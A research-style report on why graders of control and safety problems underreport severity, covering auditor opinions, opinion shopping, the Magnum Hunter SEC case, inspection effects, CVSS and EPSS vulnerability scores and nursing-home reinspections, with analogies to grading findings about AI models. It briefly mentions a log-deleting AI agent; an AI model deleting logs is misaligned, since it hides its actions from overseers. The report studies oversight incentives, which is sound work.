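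Auditors can also have their own reasons for preferring a low grade. Bennett and Hatfield (2013) found that auditors under deadline pressure judged a control problem less material, especially when they were to blame for the pressure. A higher grade would have meant more work when they were already short of time. This result is closer to strategic downgrading than those of the other experiments, though the auditors may not have been aware that they were downgrading.

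### Getting managers to accept the top grade

Auditors and clients may also negotiate grades. Gooden-Sanderson cites a survey in which 67% of audit partners had negotiated changes to the accounts with more than half of their clients, and argues that control grades probably involve similar bargaining. Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, had heard anecdotally that auditors struggled to convince clients of a material weakness when the accounts contained no material error, and in a 2015 speech, *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*, she asked researchers to investigate.

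Gooden-Sanderson tested what makes managers more willing to accept the top grade. In the experiment, 115 accounting professionals, who averaged nine years' experience of assessing controls, took the role of managers. In some versions of the case, the auditors had used the company's own internal auditors to help test the controls. The problem was also more ambiguous in some versions, where the possible error was clearly large but its likelihood barely met the threshold for a material weakness. In the less ambiguous versions, the error was clearly likely but its size barely met the threshold.

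When the problem was more ambiguous, managers were more willing to accept the top grade if their own internal auditors had helped with the tests. This effect disappeared, and may have reversed, when the problem was less ambiguous. The experiment measured whether managers accepted a grade the auditor had already chosen, so we can't tell from it how often real auditors give in. But managers at one company could readily accept a grade that managers at another would dispute for the same flaw, depending on who had done the testing.

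A drawback of relying on internal auditors is that they may be more lenient towards entity-level weaknesses, the kind that Donelson and colleagues linked to fraud already under way. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) describes an experiment in which internal auditors were less likely to give the top grade to an entity-level weakness in "tone at the top", the example that senior executives set, than to a weakness in a specific process. They may have graded strategically because they were reluctant to criticise their superiors, or they may honestly have found it harder to link a bad example to an error in the accounts.

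### Choosing the grader

A company that cannot persuade its auditor to change an opinion may be able to switch to another auditor. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, looked for this in US data from 2005 to 2011. For each company, they estimated the probability of an adverse opinion if it kept its auditor and if it dismissed the auditor. If the estimates were, for example, 12% with the old auditor and 7% with a new one, a company that switched would fit the pattern of shopping for a clean opinion. A company that kept its auditor would also fit the pattern if the estimated probability was higher with a new one.

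Newton and colleagues concluded that companies did shop successfully for clean opinions, because companies' decisions followed this pattern often enough. Shopping happened mainly where audit firms competed strongly for clients. Among companies that dismissed their auditors, it was more likely when the dismissal came in the third quarter of the year or later, when managers could better predict the auditor's verdict.

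This is the best statistical evidence here for a strategic cause, because the pattern depends on what the company stands to gain. Its weakness is that nobody can observe the opinion a company would have received from the auditor it did not choose. If the model omits something that affects both the choice of auditor and the quality of the controls, an ordinary change of auditor could look like opinion shopping.

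Companies can benefit from shopping for an auditor even when every auditor is honest, because honest auditors sometimes disagree. Suppose two auditors each have an independent 50% chance of calling a borderline flaw a material weakness, the most severe grade. A company that picks one at random has a 50% chance of getting that grade. If it can predict both verdicts and pick the more lenient auditor, it gets that grade only when both would give it, which is 25% of the time.

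Incentives can also affect an audit before there is a finding to grade, because an auditor who would rather not find a material weakness can do less testing. Aobdia and colleagues found signs that auditors' incentives and lack of expertise contributed to their failure to identify the relevant controls.

Outside inspection sometimes reverses a favourable opinion. Auditors replaced 33 clean opinions with adverse ones in filings for 2013, about 18% of that year's adverse opinions, and Franzel reported that a number of these changes came during or after a PCAOB inspection. The inspectors found faults in the control audit in 36% of the combined audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2013, up from 16% in 2010. The PCAOB does not choose its inspections at random, so these percentages cannot be applied to all audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*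 cites interviews suggesting that auditors regard inspectors' criticisms as differences in professional judgement. An inspector's disagreement therefore does not show whether the first grade was strategic, careless or a reasonable reading of the evidence.

### The Magnum Hunter case

In March 2016, the SEC penalised a Texas oil and gas company, Magnum Hunter Resources, and four people over a single grade. *SEC Administrative Case Reinforces Current Emphasis on Internal Controls*, by the law firm WilmerHale, called it a "pure" control case because the SEC did not combine it with other accounting charges. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Ronald D. Ormand* (2016), the settled order against the company's chief financial officer.

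Magnum Hunter grew faster than its accounting department could handle. Its revenue rose from $6 million in 2009 to $23 million in 2010 and more than $100 million in 2011, mostly because it bought other businesses. In February 2011, Wayne Gray, the partner in charge of the outside audit, told executives and the audit committee that the accounting department had "manpower issues". By November, the staff were no longer completing the accounts every month. The chief accounting officer, David Krueger, signed off on one quarterly report five days after the company filed it.

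In February 2012, Joseph Allred, a consultant the company had hired to test its controls, reported that the potential for error in such a compressed work environment presented "substantial risk", and that senior staff had little time to review anything because they were busy recording transactions. But he graded the problem a significant deficiency, without explaining why. Krueger and Ronald Ormand, the chief financial officer, accepted the grade without adding their own analysis. They also reasoned that there could be no material weakness because nobody had found a material error.

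Gray reached the same grade even though he had told the audit committee that the company did not have adequate control over its financial reporting. His reasons were that the audit had found no material errors, the company had recently hired more accountants, and the existing staff were competent although overworked. His team's only written assessment of severity was a summary spreadsheet, in which they attributed the delays mostly to combining the newly bought businesses and assessed two corrections to the accounts separately.

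The SEC rejected this reasoning because a material weakness does not require an actual error and planned improvements cannot affect a year-end grade. The company had settled on the middle grade, so it told investors that its controls were effective.

In November 2012, Magnum Hunter corrected its second-quarter accounts, mainly because it had understated the cost of paying people in shares and options. The person responsible for checking the calculation had approved it without reviewing it. Gray told the audit committee that the root cause was the staffing problem. The company then disclosed three material weaknesses, and its late annual report for 2012 disclosed 14. An internal analysis concluded that the company had apparently never fixed the significant deficiency from 2011. The audit committee had therefore received a warning from the original grade that investors did not receive.

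The company, which had filed for bankruptcy in December 2015, agreed to pay $250,000, subject to approval by a bankruptcy court. Ormand agreed to pay $25,000 and Allred $15,000. Krueger and Gray accepted suspensions from practising as accountants before the SEC and could apply for reinstatement after a year. All of them settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's account. Kess and Cohn, in *SEC Enforcement of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, concluded from the case that managers should not rely on a consultant's grade when they know of facts that point to a higher one.

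The case shows signs of all three causes but does not establish which was decisive. Allred had not said how large the errors might be, so he could have argued in good faith that a substantial risk of error is not the same as a reasonable possibility of a *material* error. But the emphasis on actual errors was a mistake about the rule, not just a different reading of the evidence.

Anchoring is also plausible. Ormand and Krueger adopted Allred's grade, and Gray and Allred both described the problem as "inadequate and inappropriately aligned staffing", a phrase two people would be unlikely to arrive at separately. The consultant, the managers and the auditor agreed on the grade, but they probably did not judge it independently.

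The need for capital was a possible motive for downgrading. A company that is buying other businesses may need outside capital, and Rice and Weber found that companies needing capital were less likely to report a weakness. But the SEC's order against Ormand describes a faulty evaluation and does not find that anyone set out to deceive investors. If Allred had written down how likely he thought an error was and how large it could be, the SEC could have compared his estimates with the definition of a material weakness and determined whether he underestimated the danger or recognised it and still chose the lower grade.

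## Studies of what happens to those who report the top grade

US companies that reported a material weakness and later had to correct their accounts generally fared worse than companies that had called their controls effective until the error came out. Auditors who give adverse opinions tend to lose business. Companies and auditors therefore both have a motive to deliberately grade a problem as less severe than it is.

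### Companies that warned investors

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, studied whether companies were punished for failing to report a weakness. They compared 134 restating companies that had given a warning with 525 that had not. For each group, they measured how often companies faced action by the SEC or a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of many investors), replaced their chief executive or chief financial officer within a year, or changed auditor. They adjusted for factors including the size of the error, how long it had lasted and how the share price reacted to the restatement.

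They found no sign that silence led to more penalties. On most measures, the companies that had given a warning did worse. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports the differences:

| Event | How much more likely for companies that had reported a weakness |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action | 5% to 10% |
| New chief executive or chief financial officer | 15% to 26% |
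| New auditor | 6% to 9% |

The press release does not specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative increases. If 20% of the silent companies faced a class action, "10% more likely" could mean 22% or 30%. Rice and colleagues also call the evidence on SEC action weaker than the rest. But the pattern held among companies that seemed to have misstated their accounts on purpose, where we would most expect a regulator to punish a false report of effective controls.

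The researchers' explanation is that a warning is evidence that the company knew about the problem. Investors who sue over false accounts have to show intent, and a company that has reported a weakness can't plausibly claim later that it didn't know about it. Weber said in the UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015) that the SEC also finds it easier to pursue managers who admitted a problem early than managers who say the error surprised them.

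This explains the lawsuits better than the job losses, since a board can replace an executive without proving intent. Directors may instead have been punishing managers for failing to fix a known weakness in time, not for reporting it. Even so, executives may be reluctant to report a weakness.

The companies that gave warnings may also have been in more trouble to begin with. Wans's *Three essays on material weakness disclosures, restatement announcements, and auditor's litigation risk* found that they tended to be in industries where lawsuits are common, and that they performed worse afterwards. Some of them would probably have faced lawsuits and replaced their managers even if they had not given warnings.

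### Cheaper lawsuits and larger share-price falls

A later study by He, Sarath and Wans, *Material weakness disclosures and restatement announcements* (2019), gives a more favourable picture of early reporting. The researchers matched each restatement to a material weakness in the same area of accounting, then compared companies that had reported the weakness before the restatement with those that reported it at the same time or later. The two groups were equally likely to face a class action, but courts dismissed more of the cases against early reporters, and the early reporters that settled paid much less.

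The two studies may have reached different results on lawsuits because they used different comparison groups. Lawsuits were less likely in the study by He and colleagues if a company never reported a weakness connected with the restatement. Of the 525 companies in the 2015 study that had not reported a weakness before their restatement, 314 acknowledged one afterwards and 211 did not. If investors sued 30% of early reporters, 30% of late reporters and 15% of companies that never reported, the rate for all 525 companies would be 24%. Early reporters would then seem 6 percentage points more likely to face a lawsuit, even though reporting early rather than late made no difference. This difference in comparison groups could not explain any estimate that Rice and colleagues based only on the 314 late reporters.

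Counting lawsuits also leaves out how much they cost:

expected cost = chance of a lawsuit × chance that it survives dismissal × settlement

Early reporters could face more lawsuits, as Rice and colleagues found, and still pay less. For example, if late reporters have a 25% chance of a lawsuit, 60% of cases survive and the average settlement is $10 million, their expected cost is $1.5 million. If early reporters have a 30% chance of a lawsuit, 50% of cases survive and the average settlement is $6 million, their expected cost is $0.9 million.

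Recent settlements are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Cornerstone Research's *Accounting Class Action Filings and Settlements* covers cases settled in 2025, 18 of which alleged weak controls. The median settlement was $4.8 million in the 13 cases where the company had publicly announced a weakness and $14.8 million in the only five where it had not. The companies may have announced the weakness after the error was known. Companies with material weaknesses also tend to be small, which could explain the smaller settlements.

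He et al. found that early reporters' shares fell further than those of late reporters when the restatement came. We might expect a smaller fall after an early warning, because investors have already marked the shares down. The researchers suggest that investors saw an early weakness as a sign of wider problems.

Wans found that investors reacted much less to a material weakness disclosed after a restatement, because they already knew the bad news. A company can therefore expect the mildest reaction when it reports the top grade too late to warn anyone. For executives, however, the grade may be less damaging than earlier research suggested. That research had linked material weaknesses to managers losing their jobs, but the link became much weaker once Wans took restatements into account.

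### Audit offices with a strict reputation

Auditors have their own reasons to avoid giving an adverse opinion, their top grade. A client that receives one may leave, and Newton and colleagues found that companies succeed in shopping for clean opinions. Cowle and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Make Me Look Bad*, studied whether adverse opinions also make an auditor less attractive to companies that had not received one. They measured the growth of individual audit offices, excluding clients that left after receiving an adverse opinion.

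Audit offices that issued more adverse opinions grew more slowly. Their growth in clients was 2.8% lower and they collected 4.2% less in fees, according to Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*. Offices recovered some of the lost growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions.

The effect was stronger if the criticised client was prominent or the weakness was entity-level. Donelson and colleagues linked entity-level weaknesses to fraud already under way, so auditors may lose the most by reporting the kind of weakness that investors most need to know about.

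An earlier draft, Cowle and Rowe's *Don't make me look bad* (2019), gives more detail, although its estimates differ from the published ones. It covers 4,996 office-years from 2004 to 2016, a quarter of which included at least one adverse opinion. Each additional adverse opinion was associated with 2.2% lower growth in clients and 6.1% lower growth in fees over the next year. For the average office, which had 13 clients, that is about one fewer client for every three or four adverse opinions. The effect was smaller in the second year and undetectable in the third. It came more from attracting fewer new clients than from losing existing ones.

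The draft's results were similar when the researchers compared each office with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences between offices, and when they excluded clients that the auditor had chosen to drop. These checks count against the possibility that growth was slower because an office was already in decline.

An audit office could reasonably accept lost clients and slower growth in return for safer clients. In the draft, the offices that issued adverse opinions ended up with a smaller share of clients whose accounts showed signs of misstatement. Those clients are the most likely to involve an auditor in a lawsuit, and Wans found that auditors who faced a high risk of litigation were more likely to give adverse opinions.

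Investors lose from this exchange even if the auditor gains. Clients that left a strict office after receiving a clean opinion tended to move to offices that gave fewer adverse opinions. If the riskiest companies are the most likely to move, lenient offices end up auditing the companies that most need strict grading.

The draft also cites a 2018 lawsuit in which Mauro Botta, a former senior manager at the audit firm PwC, alleged that a partner had said the firm could not report a material weakness and remain competitive. One plaintiff's allegation is much weaker evidence than the growth figures, but the kind of pressure he alleged could produce those figures.

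### Partners who sign the opinion

The partner in charge of an audit may have more to lose than the office. Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, followed partners after they gave an adverse opinion to a client. Audit firms were significantly more likely to reassign these partners the following year. The partners also ended up with lower-paying and less prestigious clients, and these effects lasted at least three years.

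The consequences were worse if the client was important to the local office. They were also worse outside the four largest audit firms, probably because smaller firms depend more on keeping each client happy.

Partners who took over a client that already had an adverse opinion, and gave it another one, suffered no such consequences. This helps rule out that partners suffer merely from working with troubled clients, because the new partner had the same client and gave the same grade. The consequences seem to fall on the person who gives the top grade first. The first adverse opinion also gives investors the most new information.

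Ho, in *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners who Give Adverse Internal Control*, reports figures from a March 2023 draft, since the published abstract gives no amounts. The draft covers opinions filed from 2017 to 2020, and its test of reassignment uses 8,111 client-years. Clients were about 4.4% more likely to get a new partner if their current one had given an adverse opinion. Total client fees grew 14.7% less for partners who had given adverse opinions than for other partners, a difference of $480,690 for a partner with an average portfolio of $3.27 million.

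The draft also estimates that partners who had given the top grade lost $640,920 in fees from companies that need an auditor's opinion on their controls, and gained $186,390 from companies that don't. Audit firms were therefore moving these partners towards work that didn't require a public grade.

The fees go to the audit firm, so a partner does not personally lose $480,690. Cowle said in Accounting Today's *Firms remove partners who fault clients' internal controls* that other research links partners' pay to the size of their portfolios, but the study did not measure pay.

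A firm might also reassign a partner for good reasons. An adverse opinion can reveal that the same partner missed the weakness in earlier years, and a new partner may work better with an angry client. Neither reason easily explains why the partner's *other* clients would be affected. In *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*, Bakke and Rowe (2026) recommend that audit firms protect partners who give justified adverse opinions, and that regulators and audit committees monitor reassignments.

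### Inspectors who check the grading

Audit firms also face pressure in the other direction. In 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. Poor inspection results can hurt an auditor's pay and chances of promotion. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox tested whether the inspections changed auditors' behaviour. The figures here come from their 2015 draft, and the published 2017 version has the same main conclusions.

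The researchers examined 13,933 auditor opinions for fiscal 2010 to 2013, of which 409 were adverse. For each audit firm, they calculated the share of inspected audits in which inspectors had criticised the work on controls. They looked at the opinions the firm gave after receiving its inspection report, and adjusted for lasting differences between firms and for changes over time that affected all firms.

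Audit firms gave more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised more of their audits for the work on controls. When the share of criticised audits rose from 2.7% to 38.5%, the predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. Criticism of other parts of the audit had no detectable effect, which suggests that auditors were responding to the criticism about controls rather than just becoming more cautious in general.

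DeFond and Lennox found no sign that auditors gave more adverse opinions indiscriminately to please the inspectors. After a critical inspection, auditors were more likely to give adverse opinions to clients whose accounts later proved wrong, and the link between adverse opinions and wrong accounts did not weaken. Audit firms that had given more adverse opinions before an inspection did not get a more favourable inspection report.

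The draft's figures for the four largest audit firms show how the grade changed over a longer period. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Year | Adverse opinions, all clients | Adverse opinions, clients that later restated that year's accounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10.0% | 19.9% | 2.0 |
| 2010 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2.0 |
| 2013 | 3.6% | 9.0% | 2.5 |

The second column of percentages is the sensitivity of the top grade. It fell by four fifths between 2005 and 2010, then partly recovered as inspections became stricter. Yet clients that would later restate were always two to two and a half times as likely as clients in general to have the top grade. Auditors seem to have remained about equally good at telling risky clients from safe ones, but their willingness to give the top grade fell sharply and then rose somewhat. Incentives can therefore stop graders from giving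 most of their warnings without making the remaining warnings less reliable.

These sensitivities are well below the 32.4% that Rice and Weber found, partly because DeFond and Lennox included companies that had restated before and companies that never admitted a weakness.

Eight firms, which the PCAOB inspects every year, gave 94% of the 13,933 opinions, so most of the evidence on inspections comes from only 32 inspection reports. But the results were similar for smaller firms and did not depend on treating every opinion as independent.

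Inspectors achieved this without telling auditors which grade they should have given. They criticised auditors for inadequate testing in about 17% of inspected audits and for poor judgements of a weakness's severity in about 2%. None of the reports concluded that an auditor should have given an adverse opinion. Audit fees rose after critical reports, which suggests that auditors did more work, although the rise was clear only at the firms inspected annually.

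### When reporting pays

A simple model can combine these costs and penalties. Suppose a grader knows that a flaw deserves the top grade and cares only about the consequences for himself. Let:

- *c* be the immediate cost of giving the top grade, such as lost clients
- *p* be the chance that a serious failure later comes to light
- *L*₀ be the penalty after a failure if he did not give the top grade
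- *L*₁ be the penalty after a failure if he did

If he gives the top grade, his expected cost is *c* + *pL*₁. If he gives a lower one, it is *pL*₀. The top grade is therefore in his interest only if:

*c* < *p*(*L*₀ − *L*₁)

He incurs *c* whenever he reports the top grade, but the grade protects him only if a failure follows, which is unlikely. In the study by Donelson and colleagues, a fraud came to light after about 2.5% of material weaknesses. If *p* is 2.5%, the difference between the two penalties has to be more than 40 times *c* for the top grade to benefit him. Serious restatements followed 7.8% of material weaknesses in Scholz's data, and at that rate the difference has to be more than about 13 times *c*.

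Differences that large are hard to find. If a partner treated the $480,690 in lost fees as a personal cost, a warning would be worthwhile only if it reduced the later penalty by more than $19 million. Even if an earlier top grade would have spared Magnum Hunter the entire $250,000 penalty it agreed to pay, that saving would justify an immediate cost of only $6,250. If a warning always saved a company $10 million in a settlement, as a generous reading of Cornerstone's medians might suggest, it would justify an immediate cost of $250,000.

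If the penalty for early reporters after a failure, *L*₁, is at least as large as *L*₀, the right-hand side is zero or negative. No cost above zero can then satisfy the condition, so a grader who cares only about himself will never give the top grade.

The evidence does not establish which penalty is larger, and the answer may depend on who is deciding. Reporting a weakness early might save a company money in court but make the chief financial officer who prepared the report more likely to lose his job.

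### How penalties affect who reports

The sign of *L*₀ − *L*₁ also affects whether the grade predicts later failures. Suppose reporting costs a company $100,000 immediately, and a company that fails pays $2 million more if it stayed silent than if it gave a warning. Reporting then saves money on average only if the chance of failure is above 5%. A company with a 20% chance gains $300,000 on average by reporting, while one with a 1% chance loses $80,000. Self-interest therefore leads only the riskier company to report, which makes the grade more informative.

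Now suppose the penalty is $2 million higher after a warning. Reporting costs a company with a 1% chance of failure $120,000 on average, and one with a 20% chance $500,000. Neither wants to report, but the riskier company has far more reason to hide the weakness. If some graders report out of duty and others give in to pressure, the missing warnings will tend to be about the weaknesses most likely to cause failures.

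A company that reports a weakness may also fix it, which would lower the chance of failure, *p*, and could outweigh a higher penalty. But the company may be able to make the same repair without reporting anything. The repair then lowers *p* whichever grade the company gives, and a lower *p* makes the top grade even harder to justify when the penalty is larger for silence. The company would gain from reporting only if publicity made the repair faster or more thorough.

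The model is clearly incomplete, since auditors do still give adverse opinions. Some graders are honest even when it harms them. Others may face a weakness so obvious that nobody could defend a lower grade. Incentives would then mostly affect borderline cases. Executives who knowingly certify a false report also risk prison.

Inspections add a penalty that doesn't depend on a failure. If *q* is the chance that an inspector finds an unjustified low grade and *K* is the resulting penalty, the condition becomes:

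*c* < *p*(*L*₀ − *L*₁) + *qK*

Based on the draft's counts, inspectors examined roughly 8% of the largest firms' audits each year, compared with the 2.5% chance of a revealed fraud. Inspectors choose riskier audits more often, so a partner with a troubled client should expect a chance of inspection above 8%.

The same calculation applies to an outside evaluator who expects to lose a $200,000 contract by grading a finding about an AI model as critical. If the evaluator could be penalised only after a failure, and that failure had a 2.5% chance of becoming known, the penalty after a low grade would have to be over $8 million higher than the penalty after a critical grade to outweigh the lost contract. If inspectors rechecked one evaluation in ten and always recognised an unjustified grade, a penalty of just over $2 million would be enough, even if evaluators who had given early warnings were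 treated no more leniently after a failure.

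## Severity grades checked against outcomes in software security and health care

Companies pay the auditors who grade their controls, which may be one reason auditors miss so many later failures. Grades might work better where the problem is technical, the harm is physical or the grader is a public official. Researchers have checked large numbers of such grades against later attacks on software, repeat inspections of nursing homes and the written accounts in medical device reports. As in accounting, a substantial minority of serious problems in nursing homes and device reports went unrecorded or were graded too low. In software, by contrast, so many flaws score high that the score does little to identify the ones attackers will use.

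### What a software severity score measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could exploit, from 0 to 10. A scorer answers fixed questions about how hard the attack is, such as whether it works over a network or needs a password, and about the damage a successful attack would do, such as exposing data or shutting down a system. A formula turns the answers into a score.

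A CVSS score does not estimate how likely anyone is to attack. FIRST, the association of security teams that publishes CVSS, warns that it "should not be used alone to assess risk". The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services quotes this warning in its security guidance. Organisations often use the score alone anyway, for example by fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more.

Fixed questions do not guarantee consistent scores. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the questions inconsistently even for common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey of 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had the first time. This inconsistency is separate from disagreement between scorers, such as that between MIT's two reviewers of AI incidents.

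### How weakly the score predicts attacks

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, compared the severity scores of 49,599 flaws in the US government's National Vulnerability Database with records from the security company Symantec of 1,277 flaws that attackers had used. They drew random samples of flaws that resembled the attacked ones in the type of damage they could do, then checked whether those with higher scores were more likely to have been attacked, a design borrowed from the medical research that linked smoking to lung cancer. They repeated the sampling 400 times and reported the median results.

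| Sample | Attacked, score of 6 or more | Attacked, score below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the national database | 48 of 960 (5.0%) | 4 of 289 (1.4%) |
| Flaws with published code demonstrating an attack | 104 of 878 (11.8%) | 3 of 235 (1.3%) |
| Flaws in attack kits sold on the black market | 76 of 93 (81.7%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) |

In the national database sample, a score of 6 or more had a sensitivity of about 92%, but labelling the same number of flaws at random would have caught 77% of the attacked ones, because 77% of all the sampled flaws scored that high. CVSS scorers miss few attacks because they give high scores to most flaws, whereas auditors give the top grade to few companies and miss most failures. However, 95% of the CVSS scorers' warnings in this sample were false alarms.

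Allodi and Massacci's design probably makes the score look weaker than it is. They matched their samples on potential damage, one of the main components of the score, which removed much of the difference they were trying to measure. In the unmatched data, flaws that scored 9 or more made up 14% of the database but 48% of the flaws that were attacked, over three times the share expected by chance. The unmatched comparison is also biased, though, because Symantec was more likely to notice attacks on popular software. The study recorded only whether an attack had occurred, not when, so it cannot establish that each score came before the attack.

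The part of the score meant to reflect ease of attack did little to distinguish attacked flaws from the rest, because almost every flaw scored between 8 and 10 on it. Evidence of what attackers were doing, such as a flaw's inclusion in a black-market kit, was much more informative. Even low-scoring flaws in the kits were more likely to have been attacked than high-scoring flaws in the general sample, although the kits contained only ten low-scoring flaws.

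### Forecasting the attack separately

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. A statistical model updates the estimate every day using inputs such as the software's maker, the flaw's age, online discussion, any published attack code and the answers used to calculate the CVSS score. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that EPSS does not estimate how much damage an attack would do.

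To decide what to fix first, an organisation needs to know both how likely a flaw is to be attacked and how much harm an attack would do. Suppose one flaw has a 0.1% chance of being attacked next month and an attack would cost $5 million, while another has a 40% chance and an attack would cost $200,000. The expected losses are $5,000 and $80,000, so the organisation should fix the less severe flaw first. If an attack on the first flaw would cost $500 million, its expected loss would be $500,000 and the order would reverse. The two people who graded the log-deleting AI agent also stressed different quantities, and a single grade would hide that difference.

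A probability is also easier to test than a phrase such as "reasonable possibility". If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a 10% chance each, attackers should use about 100 of them in the next 30 days. If they use 20 or 300, the estimates are wrong. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) tested the third version of EPSS this way, comparing its estimates for 1 December 2022 with the attacks observed over the following 30 days.

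In the same study, EPSS scored 0.78 and CVSS scored 0.05 for how well they ranked attacked flaws above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An earlier paper, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), compares how many flaws an organisation would need to fix under each system. Fixing all 2,773 flaws with a CVSS score of at least 7 covered 63% of those that attackers exploited. With EPSS, an organisation could have covered the same share by fixing 1,091.

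The gap looks larger in newer data. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, 50.7% of flaws with a CVSS score were rated 7 or higher, and these included 74.6% of the flaws attacked in the next 30 days. That is only 1.5 times the share expected from choosing the same number of flaws at random. With EPSS, an organisation could cover roughly the same share of attacked flaws by fixing 6% of all flaws, about 12 times the share expected from random choice.

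The current version, EPSS v5, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data and about 0.025 for random guessing. Version 3's higher score of 0.78 is not directly comparable, because the developers have since widened their attack data to include malware and attacks detected on individual computers. Empirical Security builds the model and sells support for it, so it has an interest in a good result.

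Independent researchers found a smaller and less consistent advantage for version 4. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores that each flaw had 30 days after publication, so that later knowledge could not affect the comparison. It assumed that a security team could examine only the top 5% of flaws under each scoring system, and counted how many of those the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

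| Flaws published | Flaws compared | Later added to the catalogue | In the top 5% by EPSS | In the top 5% by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 38,368 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

For 2025, the top 5% of flaws ranked by EPSS included eight times as many that later entered the catalogue as chance would predict, and the top 5% ranked by CVSS included two and a half times as many. The 2026 figures are too small to show which system did better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were in neither system's top 5%.

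This test is harder than the developers' own. Empirical Security counts any attack in the next 30 days, including further attacks on flaws that criminals have used for years. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws already in the catalogue, so predicting further attacks on those flaws did not count in EPSS's favour. The accounting studies also had difficulty separating frauds already under way from new ones. The catalogue records when CISA listed a flaw rather than when attacks began, and it omits some exploited flaws.

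The CVSS result also depended on how Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties. In the 2025 data, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, but only 1,678 of the 1,919 places in the top 5% were left for them. The researchers filled those places with the flaws published earliest. Other ways of breaking the tie would have caught between three and nine of the 40 flaws, still fewer than the 16 that EPSS caught. When so many cases share a grade, a team can't use it to decide which of them to examine first, and a five-level AI scale would produce even larger ties.

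A flaw's severity ranking also depended on who scored it. One flaw from December 2025 had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside organisation a week after publication, which put it in the top 5%. By day 30 it had a score of 8.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which put it outside the top 5%. Over the same period, its EPSS probability of exploitation rose from 3.5% to 63.8%. CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in March 2026.

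EPSS's developers observe attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month. AI developers have far fewer serious failures to learn from. They could still record likelihood and severity separately, but they would need much longer to find out whether their probabilities were right.

### Inspecting the same nursing home twice

An organisation can check for undergrading without waiting for a failure if a second team grades the same thing. The US government does this with nursing homes. State inspectors visit each home about once a year and grade every problem by its severity and how many residents it affects.

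| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate jeopardy: a resident has died or been gravely injured, or could be | J | K | L |
| Actual harm of a less serious kind | G | H | I |
| No harm yet, but a risk of more than minor harm | D | E | F |
| No harm yet, and a risk of minor harm at most | A | B | C |

Grades G to L count as serious and can lead to fines or the loss of federal funding. A danger that affects every resident but has not yet hurt anyone can rank below harm to a single person, unless the danger threatens death or serious injury.

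CMS, which oversees the state inspectors, sends federal teams to reinspect some nursing homes. *Nursing Homes* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the procedure. The federal team arrives 10 to 30 working days after the state inspection, with a similar number of staff, and examines at least half of the same residents. If it finds a problem that the state team did not report, it must decide whether the state team should have reported it, given the evidence available at the time. This excludes problems that arose between the two visits.

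GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) covers 1,139 repeat inspections from fiscal 2002 to 2008. In 161 of them (14%), the federal team found at least one serious problem that the state team had missed. The share rises to 15.5% when it includes serious problems that the state team found but graded too low. The yearly share with a missed serious problem varied between 11.1% and 17.5%, without a clear trend. State teams missed milder problems much more often, in about 70% of the inspections. At one home, for example, nobody had done the required monthly drug reviews for months. The federal team graded this F, but the state team had not reported it.

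Most of the serious underreporting therefore came from state teams missing the problem, although GAO probably undercounted the problems that state teams found but graded too low. For most of the period, CMS did not require federal teams to record whether a state grade was too low, so GAO relied on optional comments. It found 87 problems that the federal team had graded serious and the state team had not, and could confirm that the state grade was too low for 32 of them.

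An earlier GAO review that looked directly for undergrading found much more of it. In 39% of 76 state inspection reports, inspectors documented a problem that they should have graded as actual harm but graded it lower. GAO had chosen homes with a history of harming residents, so the rate elsewhere was probably lower.

The 14% is a share of inspections, not of serious problems, so it does not give the sensitivity of the state grades. State inspectors reported serious problems at about one home in five in fiscal 2007. If they did the same at the reinspected homes, and had reported nothing serious at the 14% where they missed something, they identified roughly 20 of every 34 homes with a serious problem, or 59%. Rice and Weber found a much lower figure for control weaknesses, 32.4%. But CMS did not choose the reinspected homes at random, and the federal teams may have missed problems too.

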